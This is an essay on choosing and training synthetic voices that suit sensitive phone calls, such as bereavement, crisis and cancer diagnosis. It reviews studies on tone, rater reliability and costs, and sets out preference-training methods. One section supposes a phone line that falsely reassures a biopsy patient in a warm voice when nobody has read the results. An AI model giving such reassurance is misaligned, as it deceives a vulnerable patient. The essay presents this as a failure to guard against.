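A low voice can also make a worse impression. In *Surgeons' tone of voice* (Ambady, LaPlante and colleagues, 2002), 12 students rated ten-second clips of 57 surgeons in routine visits. Half the students heard versions without intelligible words. Each one-unit rise in how dominant a surgeon's tone sounded was associated with 2.74 times the odds of past malpractice claims (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 6.43). A more concerned or anxious tone was associated with lower odds, at 0.46 times (0.21 to 1.01). Warmth showed no clear association, but the interval was wide (0.18 to 7.01), so the study could easily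 have missed one.

Deep, loud speech tends to sound dominant, but the students in McHenry and colleagues' study heard generally lower-pitched speech as more caring. Rewarding low pitch alone could therefore make a voice sound either dominant or caring. In Ambady and colleagues' study, the malpractice claims came before the recordings, so they might have changed how the surgeons spoke, although Ambady and colleagues think this unlikely. Their study also left out patients in severe distress.

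Evidence from crisis lines is no more specific. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review from September 2026, covers nine studies of telephone crisis lines, all of which found less suicidal distress after the calls. The studies do not separate the effect of the counsellor's voice from that of the words or of having someone to talk to.

In *Machine Learning Approach to Identifying Empathy*, Sanjeewa, Iyer and colleagues (2025) tried to isolate the role of the voice. Two experienced helpline counsellors rated the empathy of female counsellors in 57 calls to an Australian suicide line. The researchers then used three statistical models to distinguish high-empathy from low-empathy speech by its acoustic features. Given one example of each, the best model would pick the high-empathy one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

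Callers seemed less distressed at the end of calls in which the counsellor had shown more empathy, with correlations of about −0.4 on two of three scales. But the same people rated both the empathy and the distress, without asking the callers, and a call that is going well may also make a counsellor sound kinder.

### Synthetic voices on a helpline

There is even less direct evidence on synthetic voices. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a review from October 2025, found no study that compared the empathy of voice chatbots with that of health professionals. *Voice and Choice* (2025) reports that some studies of virtual health assistants found that people trust synthetic voices less than human ones, while others found no difference. Those studies did not match the voices on prosody.

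The closest test is *Perception of Empathy in Mental Health Care Through Voice-Based Conversational Agent Prototypes* (Sanjeewa, Iyer and colleagues, 2025), in which nine synthetic female voices answered a staged suicide-helpline caller with low, medium or high empathy. Each of 306 psychology students rated three of the voices. The high-empathy voices scored 0.82 points above the low-empathy ones on a ten-point scale, and the medium ones did not differ significantly from either.

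Differences between listeners accounted for 46% of the variation in these ratings, and for 63% on a longer questionnaire. Differences between voices accounted for only 2.5% and 1.5%, though these figures probably leave out the engineered differences, which the analysis handled separately. Some people give higher scores to everything, and that alone would produce a large share for listeners even if they all preferred the same voice. The large share therefore doesn't show that listeners disagree about which voices sound empathetic.

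### A cheerful voice for a bereaved caller

Almost nobody would defend a cheerful voice in a sensitive conversation, and one experiment suggests that it can do harm beyond causing offense. In *Matching In-Car Voice with Driver State*, Jonsson, Nass and colleagues (2005) showed 40 adults either happy or disturbing film clips, then had them drive in a simulator with a "virtual passenger". The passenger's recorded voice made the same 36 remarks to everyone, in an energetic tone for half of each group and a subdued tone for the other half.

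In the experiment, drivers whose passenger's voice matched their mood had fewer than half as many accidents as the others and talked to the passenger more. Boing Boing's *A Morose and Downbeat Woman is My Co-Pilot* (2010), a later account of the experiment, reports that upset drivers with the happy voice had about twice as many accidents as upset drivers with the subdued one. Upset drivers with the happy voice also liked the voice less.

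This experiment resembles a context-swap test, but it has the advantage that the listeners were in the situation themselves and the outcome did not depend on their opinions. However, each condition had only about ten drivers, and the result for accidents is almost exactly at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Five minutes of upsetting film is also a weak substitute for a death in the family. The experiment did not test a plain, even voice, which might have suited the upset drivers as well as the subdued one did. A bereaved caller who only wants to cancel an appointment might also prefer a plain voice.

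### A calm voice for someone in panic

Jonsson and colleagues recommend matching the driver's emotion, but the voice that worked for their upset drivers did not really match theirs. The disturbing clips were meant to cause fear and revulsion as well as sadness, and nobody tested a frightened voice for the passenger. A frightened voice would be useless to a caller whose father has just collapsed.

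Observational evidence from emergency calls supports using a calm voice. In the cardiac-arrest calls that went well in *Barriers to recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency medical calls*, dispatchers gave instructions calmly, clearly and directly, and the callers followed them. Calm dispatchers did not always speak softly; one spoke slowly and loudly to get a caller to pull the patient's jaw forward. But dispatchers may also find it easier to stay calm when a call is already going well.

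Dispatchers adjust what they do when a caller is upset. *Is dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation affected by a bystander's emotional stress state* (2023) reports that dispatchers encouraged 62% of emotionally stressed callers and 54% of the others, and more often told the stressed callers how fast and how deep to press. In a simulated emergency described in *Drone delivery of an automated external defibrillator*, short encouragement such as "help is on its way" seemed to improve chest compressions, while long instructions made people stop to listen.

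Psychotherapy research on mirroring is mixed. *The Self and Its Intersubjective Synchrony in Psychotherapy*, a 2025 review, describes a study that linked more depressive symptoms to therapists adjusting to shifts in a patient's pitch. Patients also rated the relationship lower when the therapist led the matching. But *Long-term music instruction is partially associated with the development of socioemotional skills* cites a study in which the more empathetic counselling sessions had more pitch matching. These are all correlations, and a therapist might match a patient more closely because the patient is doing badly.

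The caller's voice can also be a poor indication of how serious the emergency is. The review *Features of Emergency Medical System calls* reports that most callers are calm and that a calm caller can falsely reassure the dispatcher. A system that chose its delivery only from the caller's tone could respond casually to someone calmly describing a cardiac arrest.

### A soft voice for a patient who wants plain facts

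Many patients would disagree with McHenry and colleagues, who counted a "sympathetic" voice as a good one. For *Sympathy, empathy, and compassion* (2017), Sinclair, Beamer and colleagues interviewed 53 people in a Canadian hospital who had terminal cancer and a life expectancy of under six months. Most described sympathy as unwanted pity from someone who kept their distance, and some said it left them demoralised or feeling sorry for themselves. They preferred empathy, which they felt as an attempt to understand them, and most of all compassion, which also involved doing something to help.

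On the other hand, nearly all of the patients, relatives and doctors in *Exploring Critical Components of Physician-Patient Communication* wanted doctors to use a soft tone and speak slowly. They contrasted softness with harshness, and wanted a slower pace so that they could follow the explanation. This is compatible with Sinclair and colleagues' findings, because the patients in that study objected to an attitude and mostly talked about words and behaviour, not acoustics.

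Suppose a patient asks, "What stage is it?" A slow, clear answer would give them time to take it in, but a breathy, falling voice at the same speed might make them feel that the clinic had given up on them. Both takes are soft and slow, so a rater who hears only the answer and has to say which take is more sympathetic could easily choose the breathy one, even though the patient would hate it.

### A warm voice for something false

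Suppose the phone line tells the biopsy patient, in a warm and steady voice, that the results are nothing to worry about, when nobody has read them yet. The patient would probably feel better and might rate the call highly. This immediate reaction is less useful here than in the other three cases, because the patient does not know that the results are unread.

Doctors feel this temptation too. *Greek Physicians' Skills and Factors Affecting Breaking Bad News to Cancer Patients* (2026) reports a survey of 633 Greek physicians, 27% of whom said they give hope "even if it doesn't exist". In the consultations described in *Communication patterns in decision-making consultations* (2026), oncologists sometimes delivered bad news in an optimistic tone or softened it with gentle words. Some patients' later questions suggested they had missed the news the first time.

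A developer should therefore not let warmth compensate for a false statement. One option is a gate like the ones in EchoChat's reward, so that a reply earns nothing for its voice unless its content is true.

A relieved or grave voice can mislead the patient even when every word is true, so checking the words is not enough. On the appointment line, the voice has to sound kind without hinting at the result.

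### Whose judgement counts

The patient has the strongest claim to judge whether a voice fits, because nobody else can report whether it hurt. But a patient on a real call hears only one version, may not notice false comfort, and may be unable to answer questions afterwards.

Patients can also be reluctant to criticise. Burt, Abel and colleagues (2016), in *Rating Communication in GP Consultations*, had patients in England rate their family doctor's communication straight after a visit. Four doctors who taught communication skills then rated videos of 56 of the visits. In 21 of these visits, the patient had given full marks on every question, even though the researchers had chosen many of the visits for their low patient ratings.

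The patients' and observers' scores correlated at only 0.29. The average of the four observers' scores was fairly reliable, and correcting for its remaining noise raised the correlation only to 0.33. The table shows where the patients and observers disagreed.

| Observers' rating of the visit | Patients who scored it 75 or more out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Lowest third | 42% |
| Middle third | 79% |
| Highest third | 83% |

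Patients mostly liked the visits the observers liked, but many also liked visits the observers rated poorly. Some may have given high ratings out of politeness, and others may have valued something the observers could not see on video, such as years with the same doctor. These ratings cover the whole consultation, not just the voice.

Other studies found similar gaps between observers and patients. In *Training doctors briefly and in situ to involve their patients*, trained observers agreed closely with one another, with correlations of 0.74 to 0.87. They rated patients' involvement in decisions at 0.7 to 1.4 on a scale up to 4, while the patients' own ratings averaged 3.3. In *Can we rely on simulated patients' satisfaction with their consultation*, even actors who played a patient with a fear of cancer differed from professional observers on 26% of 62 consultations. High agreement among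 panel members therefore does not show that they agree with patients.

People who have been through the same experience are a good compromise. They can compare two takes in safety and know what waiting for a result is like. HealthDay (2017) described a similar experiment in which 98 people with cancer and 92 without it watched a film of a clinician delivering a first cancer diagnosis in one of two styles. However, memories fade, and volunteers may not be typical. Of the 126 patients eligible for Sinclair and colleagues' interviews, 48 were not interested and 18 died before they could take part.

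Clinicians have seen many patients react, and know which statements are safe. EchoChat's developers drew on related expertise by choosing annotators with psychology training. But professional habits are not always good models. Haematologists in *Behavioral Patterns in Breaking Bad News Communication* sometimes raised their pitch and talked over patients when they had no good answer. In *Emergency medical triage decisions are swayed by computer-manipulated cues of physical dominance*, physicians gave a stronger emergency response to callers with deeper, more dominant-sounding voices, even when the medical needs were identical. Dispatch operators without medical training showed almost none of this bias.

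Crowd workers are cheap and numerous, and they can hear that a euphoric voice is wrong for talking about a death. Like most crowd workers, the students who rated the surgeons had no medical training, yet their impressions were related to the surgeons' records. But crowd workers judge as onlookers, and they may prefer a pitying voice because it sounds kind to them.

These strengths suggest a division of labour. Crowd workers could remove obvious mismatches, clinicians could reject takes that imply something untrue or unsafe, and people who have waited for a diagnosis could choose among the rest. Patients on real calls should then be able to overrule that choice through their reports, since a voice that keeps upsetting them does not fit.

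### Noise and different needs

Even the right group of people will disagree. If 60% of votes favour the subdued take for the biopsy patient, that could mean that everyone slightly prefers it but chooses inconsistently, or that 60% of people always want it and 40% never do.

| | One shared, slight preference | Two firm preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for the subdued take | 60% | 60% |
| Same answer when asked twice | 52% | 100% |
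| Majority of 101 raters picks the subdued take | 98% of the time | 98% of the time |
| Callers who want the bright take | None | 40% |

In the first column, adding raters solves the problem because their random errors cancel and the majority picks the take that everyone slightly prefers. In the second column, adding raters only makes the developer more confident in a choice that is wrong for two callers in five. The developer can distinguish the two cases by asking each rater twice.

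Lavan and Sutherland (2024), in *Idiosyncratic and shared contributions shape impressions from voices and faces*, used repeated ratings in this way. In their first experiment, German speakers heard 84 people say "Guten Morgen" and rated each voice twice for a quality such as friendliness. The method treats each rating as a sum:

$$y_{ijk} = \mu + v_j + p_i + (vp)_{ij} + e_{ijk}$$

Here μ is the overall average, *v<sub>j</sub>* is the listeners' shared opinion of voice *j*, and *p<sub>i</sub>* is listener *i*'s tendency to give high or low scores. The term (*vp*)<sub>*ij*</sub> is that listener's personal taste for that voice, and *e<sub>ijk</sub>* is whatever changes between the first and second rating. Without the second rating, it would be impossible to separate personal taste from this inconsistency.

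Shared impressions mattered more than personal taste in judgments of a voice's age and gender, but the two mattered about equally for trustworthiness, friendliness and competence. Listeners heard strangers say two neutral words, so the proportions may differ on a clinic's phone line, but trust and friendliness are close to what a clinic would want from its voice.

Averaging over *n* listeners reduces the uncertainty about the shared part *v<sub>j</sub>* but cannot reveal the taste of the next caller. If σ² stands for the variance of each part, the expected squared error in predicting that caller's liking for a voice, leaving aside their general generosity with scores, is:

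$$\sigma^2_{vp} + \frac{\sigma^2_{vp} + \sigma^2_{e}}{n}$$

The second term shrinks as *n* grows, and the first stays. Only information about the caller can reduce it.

Culture is one possible source of such information. A palliative-care patient in *Patients' preferences for delivering bad news in palliative care in Ethiopia* wanted a doctor to talk about general things for a while and approach bad news indirectly. That could exasperate someone who wants plain facts. However, these are individuals' wishes and mainly concern what a doctor says and in what order.

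In Sanjeewa and colleagues' helpline study, students with an Asian background gave ratings about 6.5 points higher than those from Australia, New Zealand and the rest of Oceania, on the sum of seven ten-point items. Ratings of high- and low-empathy voices differed by only 3.9 points. The researchers recommend tailoring expressions of empathy to users' demographic characteristics, but this result does not support that, because it shows that one group gave higher scores overall, not that the groups preferred different voices. A rule based on ethnicity would repeat the mistake in *ParaS2S*'s rules about gender. A caller's own words or stated wishes would be a better guide.

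### Needs that change from turn to turn

The same caller can also need different things within a few minutes. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, studied this in text conversations. Their system, CARE, writes a new scoring guide before each reply, with weights for three kinds of support: affective (recognising and accepting the person's feelings), cognitive (understanding and clarifying their situation) and proactive (helping them move forward). The reward is the weighted sum of a reply's average scores $\bar{s}_d$ on the three:

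$$r = w_{\text{aff}}\,\bar{s}_{\text{aff}} + w_{\text{cog}}\,\bar{s}_{\text{cog}} + w_{\text{pro}}\,\bar{s}_{\text{pro}}$$

Suppose a comforting reply scores 0.9, 0.4 and 0.3 on three criteria, and an explanatory one scores 0.4, 0.9 and 0.6. With invented weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the comforting reply wins by 0.63 to 0.59. Swapping the first two weights makes the explanatory reply win by 0.69 to 0.53.

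The researchers trained the generator of these guides partly on 2,800 pairs of replies, with three human judgements of each pair. Before that stage, the generator gave cognitive support the most weight throughout the conversation. Afterwards, it gave affective support the most weight in the early turns, and cognitive support overtook it around the eighth turn. The weights also varied with the user's emotion. In a test with simulated users, a dialogue model trained with these changing weights scored 91.4, compared with 64.2 when the three weights were always equal.

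An AI judge gave those scores, but people also liked the results. Fifteen annotators with psychology-related backgrounds chose CARE's reply 51.5% of the time, about twice as often as either of two competing methods. The guides predicted individual choices less well. On 166 new pairs, they matched people's preference 59.4% of the time and contradicted it 29.1% of the time, with the rest tied. The eighth turn is an average over many conversations, and a particular caller might want facts from the start.

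The study did not involve sound, but the same kind of change could affect a voice. The biopsy patient might be shaky at first and need warmth, then ask which entrance to use. Directions call for a clear, ordinary voice, and a developer who labelled the whole call "gentle" would train the system to keep consoling the patient while giving them. Yet a voice that changed with every sentence would also be unsettling. Jonsson and colleagues warn that a voice that follows a driver's emotions too quickly would be tiring and disturbing, and recommend that it respond to longer-lasting moods as well as passing feelings.

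## Collecting preferences about fit and training on them

To train a model for fit, a developer needs comparisons between takes that differ only in delivery, judged by people who know who is listening and why. Girard and colleagues' customer-service study came close, but each reply appeared in only one call, and most calls were about everyday matters such as hotels or takeaway food. A study of fit could keep much of their procedure but change the situations, the takes and the question raters answer.

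### Situations and takes

A random sample of a clinic's calls would contain too few sensitive ones. If one call in 200 concerned a death, a sample of 500 would include two or three. The developer should choose situations by type, such as bereavement, diagnosis, crisis and everyday business, and by severity within each type. Within diagnosis, for example, a patient booking a routine scan, one waiting for a result and one with confirmed cancer might each need a different voice.

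A developer can reach 500 contexts by writing 125 lines and placing each in four situations. "Can you confirm the address for me?" could come from a takeaway restaurant, a boiler repair firm, a hospice nurse arranging a visit or an ambulance dispatcher. Because the words stay the same, the model can't infer the right delivery from them, and the developer can run a context-swap test on every recording. The everyday situations matter as much as the grave ones, since without them a model could do well by always sounding subdued.

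Each line needs several deliveries, for example bright, plain, warm and steady, subdued, and openly sorrowful. Most should come from the model the developer plans to train, so that they are deliveries it can produce. Five deliveries can form ten pairs, but four pairs are enough to link all five into one ranking. The developer can vary the four pairs from line to line, while keeping them the same across each line's situations. Both deliveries in a pair should have the same voice, or raters may just choose the speaker they like.

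Both takes should also have the same average speech level, as in Girard and colleagues' study, so that listeners don't prefer one just because it is louder. A small separate test could check whether preferences change when the subdued take is played at its natural, quieter level.

Raters should hear the caller's preceding turns, because a transcript does not show whether the caller's voice shook. A short written summary can supply other facts, such as a biopsy.

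### The question and the possible answers

The instructions might read: "Maria had a biopsy last week and does not have the results yet. She has called to check her appointment. Which version would be better for her to hear?" The wording matters because listeners in Girard and colleagues' study ranked the same systems differently when the question changed. Asking which version is more sympathetic could favour one that sounds pitying.

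A forced choice produces a winner even when both takes would hurt the caller. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a dataset of human judgements on written AI answers, gave raters the option "Neither response is valid" for pairs with egregious faults. A study of voices also needs to record when both takes are unacceptable, and when both are fine. It is better to ask first whether each take is acceptable for this caller, and then which is better, with ties allowed. If "both acceptable" is one answer in a single list, some raters will choose it even when they prefer one of the takes, and that preference will be lost.

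Half the raters should hear the two takes in the opposite order, because raters may favour the one they hear last.

### How much one listener's judgement is worth

In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) measured the reliability of such comparisons. They took 100 conversations between people and AI models, each with two possible replies, and had a TTS system speak the replies in one neutral voice. One group of raters heard the replies and another read them. For each conversation, raters scored both replies from 1 to 100, then chose the better one or declared a tie. The analysis covers 94 raters, and each reply received about nine scores as audio and about nine as text.

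| | Heard | Read |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability of one rater | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Reliability of the average of about nine raters | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Average gap in scores when raters named a winner | 27.9 points | 41.7 points |
| Average time per trial | 136 seconds | 79 seconds |

Reliability here is an intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from the replies rather than the raters or chance. The differences in reliability between hearing and reading were not statistically significant.

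On average, readers and listeners scored the same reply highest for only 53 of the 100 prompts. When a user asked for an interesting fact about fish, readers preferred a reply with three facts, while listeners preferred one with a single fact. Broukhim and colleagues conclude that developers should not assume preferences collected on text carry over to speech.

That advice is sensible, but the 53% probably overstates the difference between hearing and reading. In a follow-up with 30 prompts, when the researchers randomly split each group of raters in half, the halves agreed on the winner only about 55% of the time. Two groups of listeners could therefore disagree nearly as often as listeners and readers did. However, a separate analysis found that the effect of listening varied between prompts more than chance would explain.

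The follow-up also shows why a reliability of 0.81 can mislead. It describes the scores of individual replies, and some of the variation in those scores comes from differences between prompts. Preference training relies on the difference between two takes in the same context, which is harder to measure. If *R* is the reliability of each take's average score and ρ is the correlation between the scores of the two takes in a pair, the reliability of the difference is:

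$$\frac{R - \rho}{1 - \rho}$$

With *R* at 0.81 and an assumed ρ of 0.5, this is only 0.62. A developer should run a pilot to find the actual figure before deciding how many raters to hire.

There are other reasons the results may not carry over to sensitive conversations. The two replies in each pair had different words, so raters were mostly comparing content. The researchers removed material that could distress people, and they warn against applying their results to safety-critical settings. Listeners might agree more about a bereavement call because some tones are plainly wrong for it, or they might agree less because bereaved people want different things.

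Ratings were less reliable when raters heard the conversation history than when they read it. On the same prompts, one-rater reliability was 0.17 when raters read the history, 0.07 when they heard it with a separate voice for each speaker, and 0.03 when they heard one voice read both sides. In the single-voice group, 10 of the 22 raters gave nearly all replies similar scores, so boredom or an unlucky sample may explain part of the drop. A study of fit still needs the caller's voice, but it should probably play only the last turn or two.

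Training can make raters far more consistent. In *Evaluating the Expressive Appropriateness of Speech in Rich Contexts* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 18 graduate students with a background in speech emotion scored how well lines in Mandarin audiobooks suited the story around them. One-rater reliability was 0.87, higher than the average of nine untrained raters in the other study. However, the researchers measured this on the same 14.8 minutes of audio that they used to align the students' standards. Such training also teaches raters the researchers' idea of what fits, which may differ from a patient's.

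Even specialists can find tone hard to judge. The three linguists in Bamgbose and colleagues' study agreed less on whether an emotion was appropriate (0.60) than on whether the phrasing divided a sentence in the right places (0.73).

### What the study would cost

With 500 contexts, four pairs in each and nine raters per pair, the study would collect 18,000 judgements. At 136 seconds each, they would take 680 hours. At $12 an hour, the rate Broukhim and colleagues paid, raters would cost $8,160.

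The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the benefit of adding raters:

$$R_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Here *r* is the reliability of one rater and *R<sub>k</sub>* is the reliability of the average of *k* raters. If *r* is 0.312, averaging nine raters gives a reliability of 0.80 and averaging 20 gives 0.90, so going from 0.80 to 0.90 more than doubles the cost. The table compares several versions of the study, all at $12 an hour.

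| Version | Judgements | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine raters, 136 seconds per judgement | 18,000 | 680 | $8,160 |
| Twenty raters, 136 seconds | 40,000 | 1,511 | $18,133 |
| Nine raters, 181 seconds, with the history played aloud | 18,000 | 905 | $10,860 |
| Nine raters, 40 seconds, with short clips | 18,000 | 200 | $2,400 |

The 181 seconds is the average that Broukhim and colleagues planned for when they played the history. The 40 seconds comes from Girard and colleagues' estimate of 20 minutes for 30 comparisons. Replies on a phone line are usually short, so the real figure could be close to the lowest one.

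None of these totals includes platform fees, replacements for careless raters or support for distressed ones. In Broukhim and colleagues' study, 13% of listeners failed an attention check. Experts would cost much more than the crowd. If two clinicians each spent 136 seconds on every one of the 2,000 combinations of pair and context, they would need 151 hours in total, which would cost about $15,100 at an assumed $100 an hour.

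The developer could also assign more raters to each test pair than to each training pair, because training can average out errors over many pairs, while a test needs a reliable answer for each one. Testing on 25 lines with 20 raters per pair would take 8,000 judgements. Training on the other 100 lines with six raters per pair would take 9,600, which keeps the total below 18,000. This would give 1,600 training pairs, as many as in eight rounds of Shin and colleagues' iterative DPO, which used 200 pairs per round.

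Broukhim and colleagues suggest saving money by hiring fewer raters when an AI model gives two replies very different scores. In those cases, one listener agreed with the panel's choice 76% of the time, compared with 52% when the AI scores were close. This would be risky for two takes of the same words, because an AI judge that relies on the words would score them similarly even if one would upset the caller.

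### Consent, acted calls and harm to raters

Recordings of real calls would show how distressed people sound, but they are difficult to collect. Someone who has just reported a death is in no position to consider a request to play the call to strangers. A clinic could ask a few weeks later, explain who would hear the recording, and make clear that refusing would not affect care. It should also set a deadline for withdrawing a recording, because deleting the file does not remove what a trained model has learned from it.

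Removing names is not enough to protect privacy, because friends may recognise a voice and a call can reveal details about relatives who never consented. Laws on recording calls and sharing health information also vary by place. An actor could re-record the caller's side with the identifying details changed. This would keep the caller's voice private, but using the story would still require consent.

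Fully acted calls avoid most of these problems. The actors Girard and colleagues recorded had agreed that researchers could play the recordings to new listeners. But an actor may show grief more openly than a real caller would, and raters might then choose a more sorrowful reply. People who have been through a bereavement or diagnosis could help write and direct the scenes. The developer could also check a sample of the results against a small set of real calls used with the callers' consent.

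The raters need protection too. Girard and colleagues judged their study benign enough not to need outside ethical review, but it would be hard to say that of a study that plays suicide calls. Recruiters should name the topics in advance and let people exclude any of them. Raters should be able to skip a clip or stop without losing pay, and have someone to contact if a call upsets them. Mixing in everyday calls and limiting the number of serious ones in a session would also help.

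These safeguards can bias the data, because the people a subject hurts most are likely to skip it, and the developer may need their judgements most. Recording how often people skip each type of call would at least show where this is happening. People with relevant experience could also help without listening to crisis calls, such as by reviewing written descriptions of how a voice should sound.

### When the caller hears only one delivery

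A caller in a real conversation hears one take and cannot compare it with another. The caller might later say that the voice was fine or that it was upsetting. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a training method for this kind of label, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization. It gives each output *y* a value:

$$v(y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y) - z_0]\big) & \text{if the label is good} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,[z_0 - h(y)]\big) & \text{if the label is bad} \end{cases}$$

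As in DPO, *h*(*y*) is the log-ratio between the model in training and the reference model. The reference point *z*<sub>0</sub> estimates how far the model has moved from the reference overall, and λ<sub>D</sub> and λ<sub>U</sub> weight the good and bad examples. Training raises the average value. If λ<sub>D</sub> is 1, β is 0.1, *h*(*y*) is 2 and *z*<sub>0</sub> is 1, the value of a good take is σ(0.1), or about 0.52. Making the take more likely raises its value, but if the model moves away from the reference indiscriminately, *z*<sub>0</sub> rises too and cancels the gain.

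The weights are useful when complaints are rare. Suppose 950 of 1,000 callers rate the voice acceptable and 50 do not. Ethayarajh and colleagues usually recommend giving the good examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones. With λ<sub>D</sub> at 1, λ<sub>U</sub> would be between about 13 and 19. They suggest that bad examples may deserve more total weight when avoiding harm is the priority, so a clinic might set λ<sub>U</sub> above 19.

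In tests on text models, KTO did about as well as DPO or better. In one test, Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one reply to each prompt, which removed 72% of the data. A KTO model trained on the remaining data beat reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for a DPO model trained on all the pairs, though the margins of error overlap.

Kotoge and Sasaki found a much larger advantage for KTO in TTS. They trained a model to pronounce a Japanese word that is read *karai* when it means "spicy" and *tsurai* when it means "hard". The model usually got a given sentence right every time or wrong every time, so only 10.5% of the utterances had both a good and a bad take. DPO needs both, so it could use only 1,500 samples, while KTO could use 9,000. For a male voice, the share of correct readings rose from 67% to 69% with DPO and to 95% with KTO.

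Their own method, TKTO, also estimates which tokens made a take good or bad. It trains one helper model on the labels and another on the same labels reversed. Let *d<sub>t</sub>* be the log-probability that the first helper gives to token *t*, minus the log-probability that the second gives it. The token's weight is then:

$$w_t = e^{\,\mu\,\min(U,\;\max(L,\;d_t))}$$

The limits *L* and *U* stop extreme differences from dominating. Because μ is positive for good takes and negative for bad ones, a token in a bad take gets a large weight, and is penalized more, when the first helper assigns it a much lower probability than the second does.

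For the male voice, TKTO raised accuracy only from 95.2% to 95.8%, so most of the improvement came from the extra data. It helped more in a test with a Chinese character, where accuracy rose from 83% to 90%. Kotoge and Sasaki tested pronunciation but not tone. Token weights may help less with tone, because a misread word affects a few tokens, whereas a careless tone usually runs through the whole sentence. They could still be useful when the problem is limited to one word, such as a cheerful lift on "Tuesday".

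Labels from live calls can also be misleading, because a bereaved caller may describe a call as upsetting whatever the voice was like. KTO uses the same reference point for all the calls in a batch, so such labels would make it lower the probability of every delivery used in bereavement calls and could shift the model towards untested ones. Giving good and bad labels equal total weight within each type of situation would reduce this risk. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that KTO settles contradictory feedback in favour of the majority, so callers with other wishes would not get the delivery they prefer unless the model's input identifies them.

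Live feedback should therefore refine a voice that has already passed the listening study. The system could vary its delivery among takes that raters found acceptable, but it should never test a doubtful one on a caller in crisis to collect a label. It should also wait until later to ask about the voice, and treat a missing answer as missing data, not as approval.

### A training recipe

The model's input has to include the context the raters had, such as the preceding turns, a summary of the situation and anything the caller has said about how they want to be spoken to. Some training examples should leave out the summary, because patient files are sometimes incomplete. For these, the preferred take should be one that raters accepted for that line in every situation, which will often be the plain take.

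Next, the developer should check that the model can produce suitable deliveries at all. If a fraction *p* of its takes fit a given context, the chance that a group of *n* takes includes at least one of them is:

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each take has probability *p* of being good, a group of eight has a 57% chance of containing at least one good take when *p* is 10%, but only an 8% chance when *p* is 1%. In the second case, GRPO would rarely have a good take to reinforce, so the developer should first fine-tune the model on recordings of the missing delivery.

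Rare contexts can still have little influence on training, even when the model receives them as input. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) proposes a loss that combines the average over groups with the loss of the worst group:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\chi)\sum_{g} \mu_g\,\mathcal{L}_g + \chi\,\max_g \mathcal{L}_g$$

𝓛<sub>*g*</sub> is the DPO loss for group *g*, μ<sub>*g*</sub> is the group's weight, and χ sets the balance. If the bereavement group makes up 10% of the data and has the highest loss, setting χ to 0.5 raises its share of the total weight from 10% to 55%.

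However, the group with the highest loss may be the one whose raters disagree most. The average DPO loss can't fall below log 2 (about 0.69) where raters split evenly between two takes, or below about 0.33 where 90% agree. The developer should subtract this minimum from each group's loss before looking for the worst group, or training may concentrate on a disagreement it can't resolve. For reinforcement learning, *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) addresses a similar problem by computing each output's advantage relative to its own preference group.

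Preferences alone do not show whether a take is good enough. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) describes a reward model for text that also learns from a choice to reject an answer. Its score is the log-odds of choosing the answer over rejecting it, so a score above zero means that people are more likely to accept it than not. The separate question about acceptability would let a developer calculate a similar score for each take:

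$$a(x,c,y) = \log\frac{P(\text{acceptable})}{1 - P(\text{acceptable})}$$

A sensitive conversation needs a floor above zero. Suppose the clinic requires 90% of raters to find a take acceptable, which sets the floor at log 9, or about 2.2. For the biopsy patient, 60% of raters prefer a breathy, sorrowful take to a plain one, but 20% find it unacceptable, so it scores 1.4 and fails. The plain take, which only 3% find unacceptable, scores 3.5 and passes. Training would then use preferences only to choose among takes above the floor. If the system has no such take for a call, it can pass the caller to a person.

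Pairs in which both takes are unacceptable should not go into DPO, which would treat the less harmful take as a good example. Both takes can instead serve as bad examples for KTO and help train the acceptability score. Results for text differ on how much the absolute quality of a pair matters. *AIR* (2025) found that pairs of good answers taught a model considerably more than pairs of poor ones with a similar gap in scores. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) found that absolute quality had only a slight effect. Neither result would justify teaching a voice to prefer the milder of two harmful tones.

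For GRPO, the developer also needs a reward model that can score new takes in context. The audiobook study by Wang and colleagues offers a possible design. One model reads the story and predicts a suitable emotion, rhythm and intonation, and a second compares the recording with that plan. After training on 14.65 hours of human-labelled speech, the second model's scores correlated with human scores at 0.72. The best of ten general audio models reached 0.36 when given the same plans. A similar model for phone calls would need its own labels, because audiobook narrators perform for an audience.

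### Failures that a context-swap test would expose

A model can learn the wrong pattern even from good data. Context-swap tests can reveal this, but which pair of contexts to use depends on the failure being tested for.

| Failure | Result that would expose it |
|---|---|
| The model uses one hushed voice for everything | The swap effect between dental and biopsy calls is near zero, and scores in dental calls have fallen since training |
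| The model ignores the context | The swap effect is near zero, and scores have hardly changed since training |
| The model reacts to words such as "biopsy" | The swap effect is large between dental and biopsy calls, but near zero between a patient waiting for results and one whose biopsy was clear |
| The model copies the caller's emotion | With one calm and one frightened caller in the same situation, raters prefer the steadier take for both |
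| The voice hints at bad news | The swap effect is near zero between a patient waiting for results and one with confirmed cancer, and raters find both takes too grave for the first |
| The model has learned the crowd's taste | The swap effect is positive among crowd workers, but near zero or negative among people who have waited for a diagnosis |

Any loss of quality that affects both takes equally cancels out in a swap effect, so the developer should also compare average scores before and after training, and use a speech recogniser to check that the words are still clear.

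The test itself is cheap. In Broukhim and colleagues' follow-up, an individual listener's scores varied by about 19 points out of 100 for reasons unrelated to the reply or to how generously the listener scored in general. If each of the 25 test lines had two contexts, with 20 raters judging both takes in each, the standard error of the average swap effect would be about:

$$\frac{2 \times 19}{\sqrt{20 \times 25}} \approx 1.7 \text{ points}$$

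The test would then usually detect a true effect of 5 points, though differences between lines would add some uncertainty. Each pair of contexts in the table would need 1,000 judgements, which would cost about $450 at 136 seconds each and $12 an hour.
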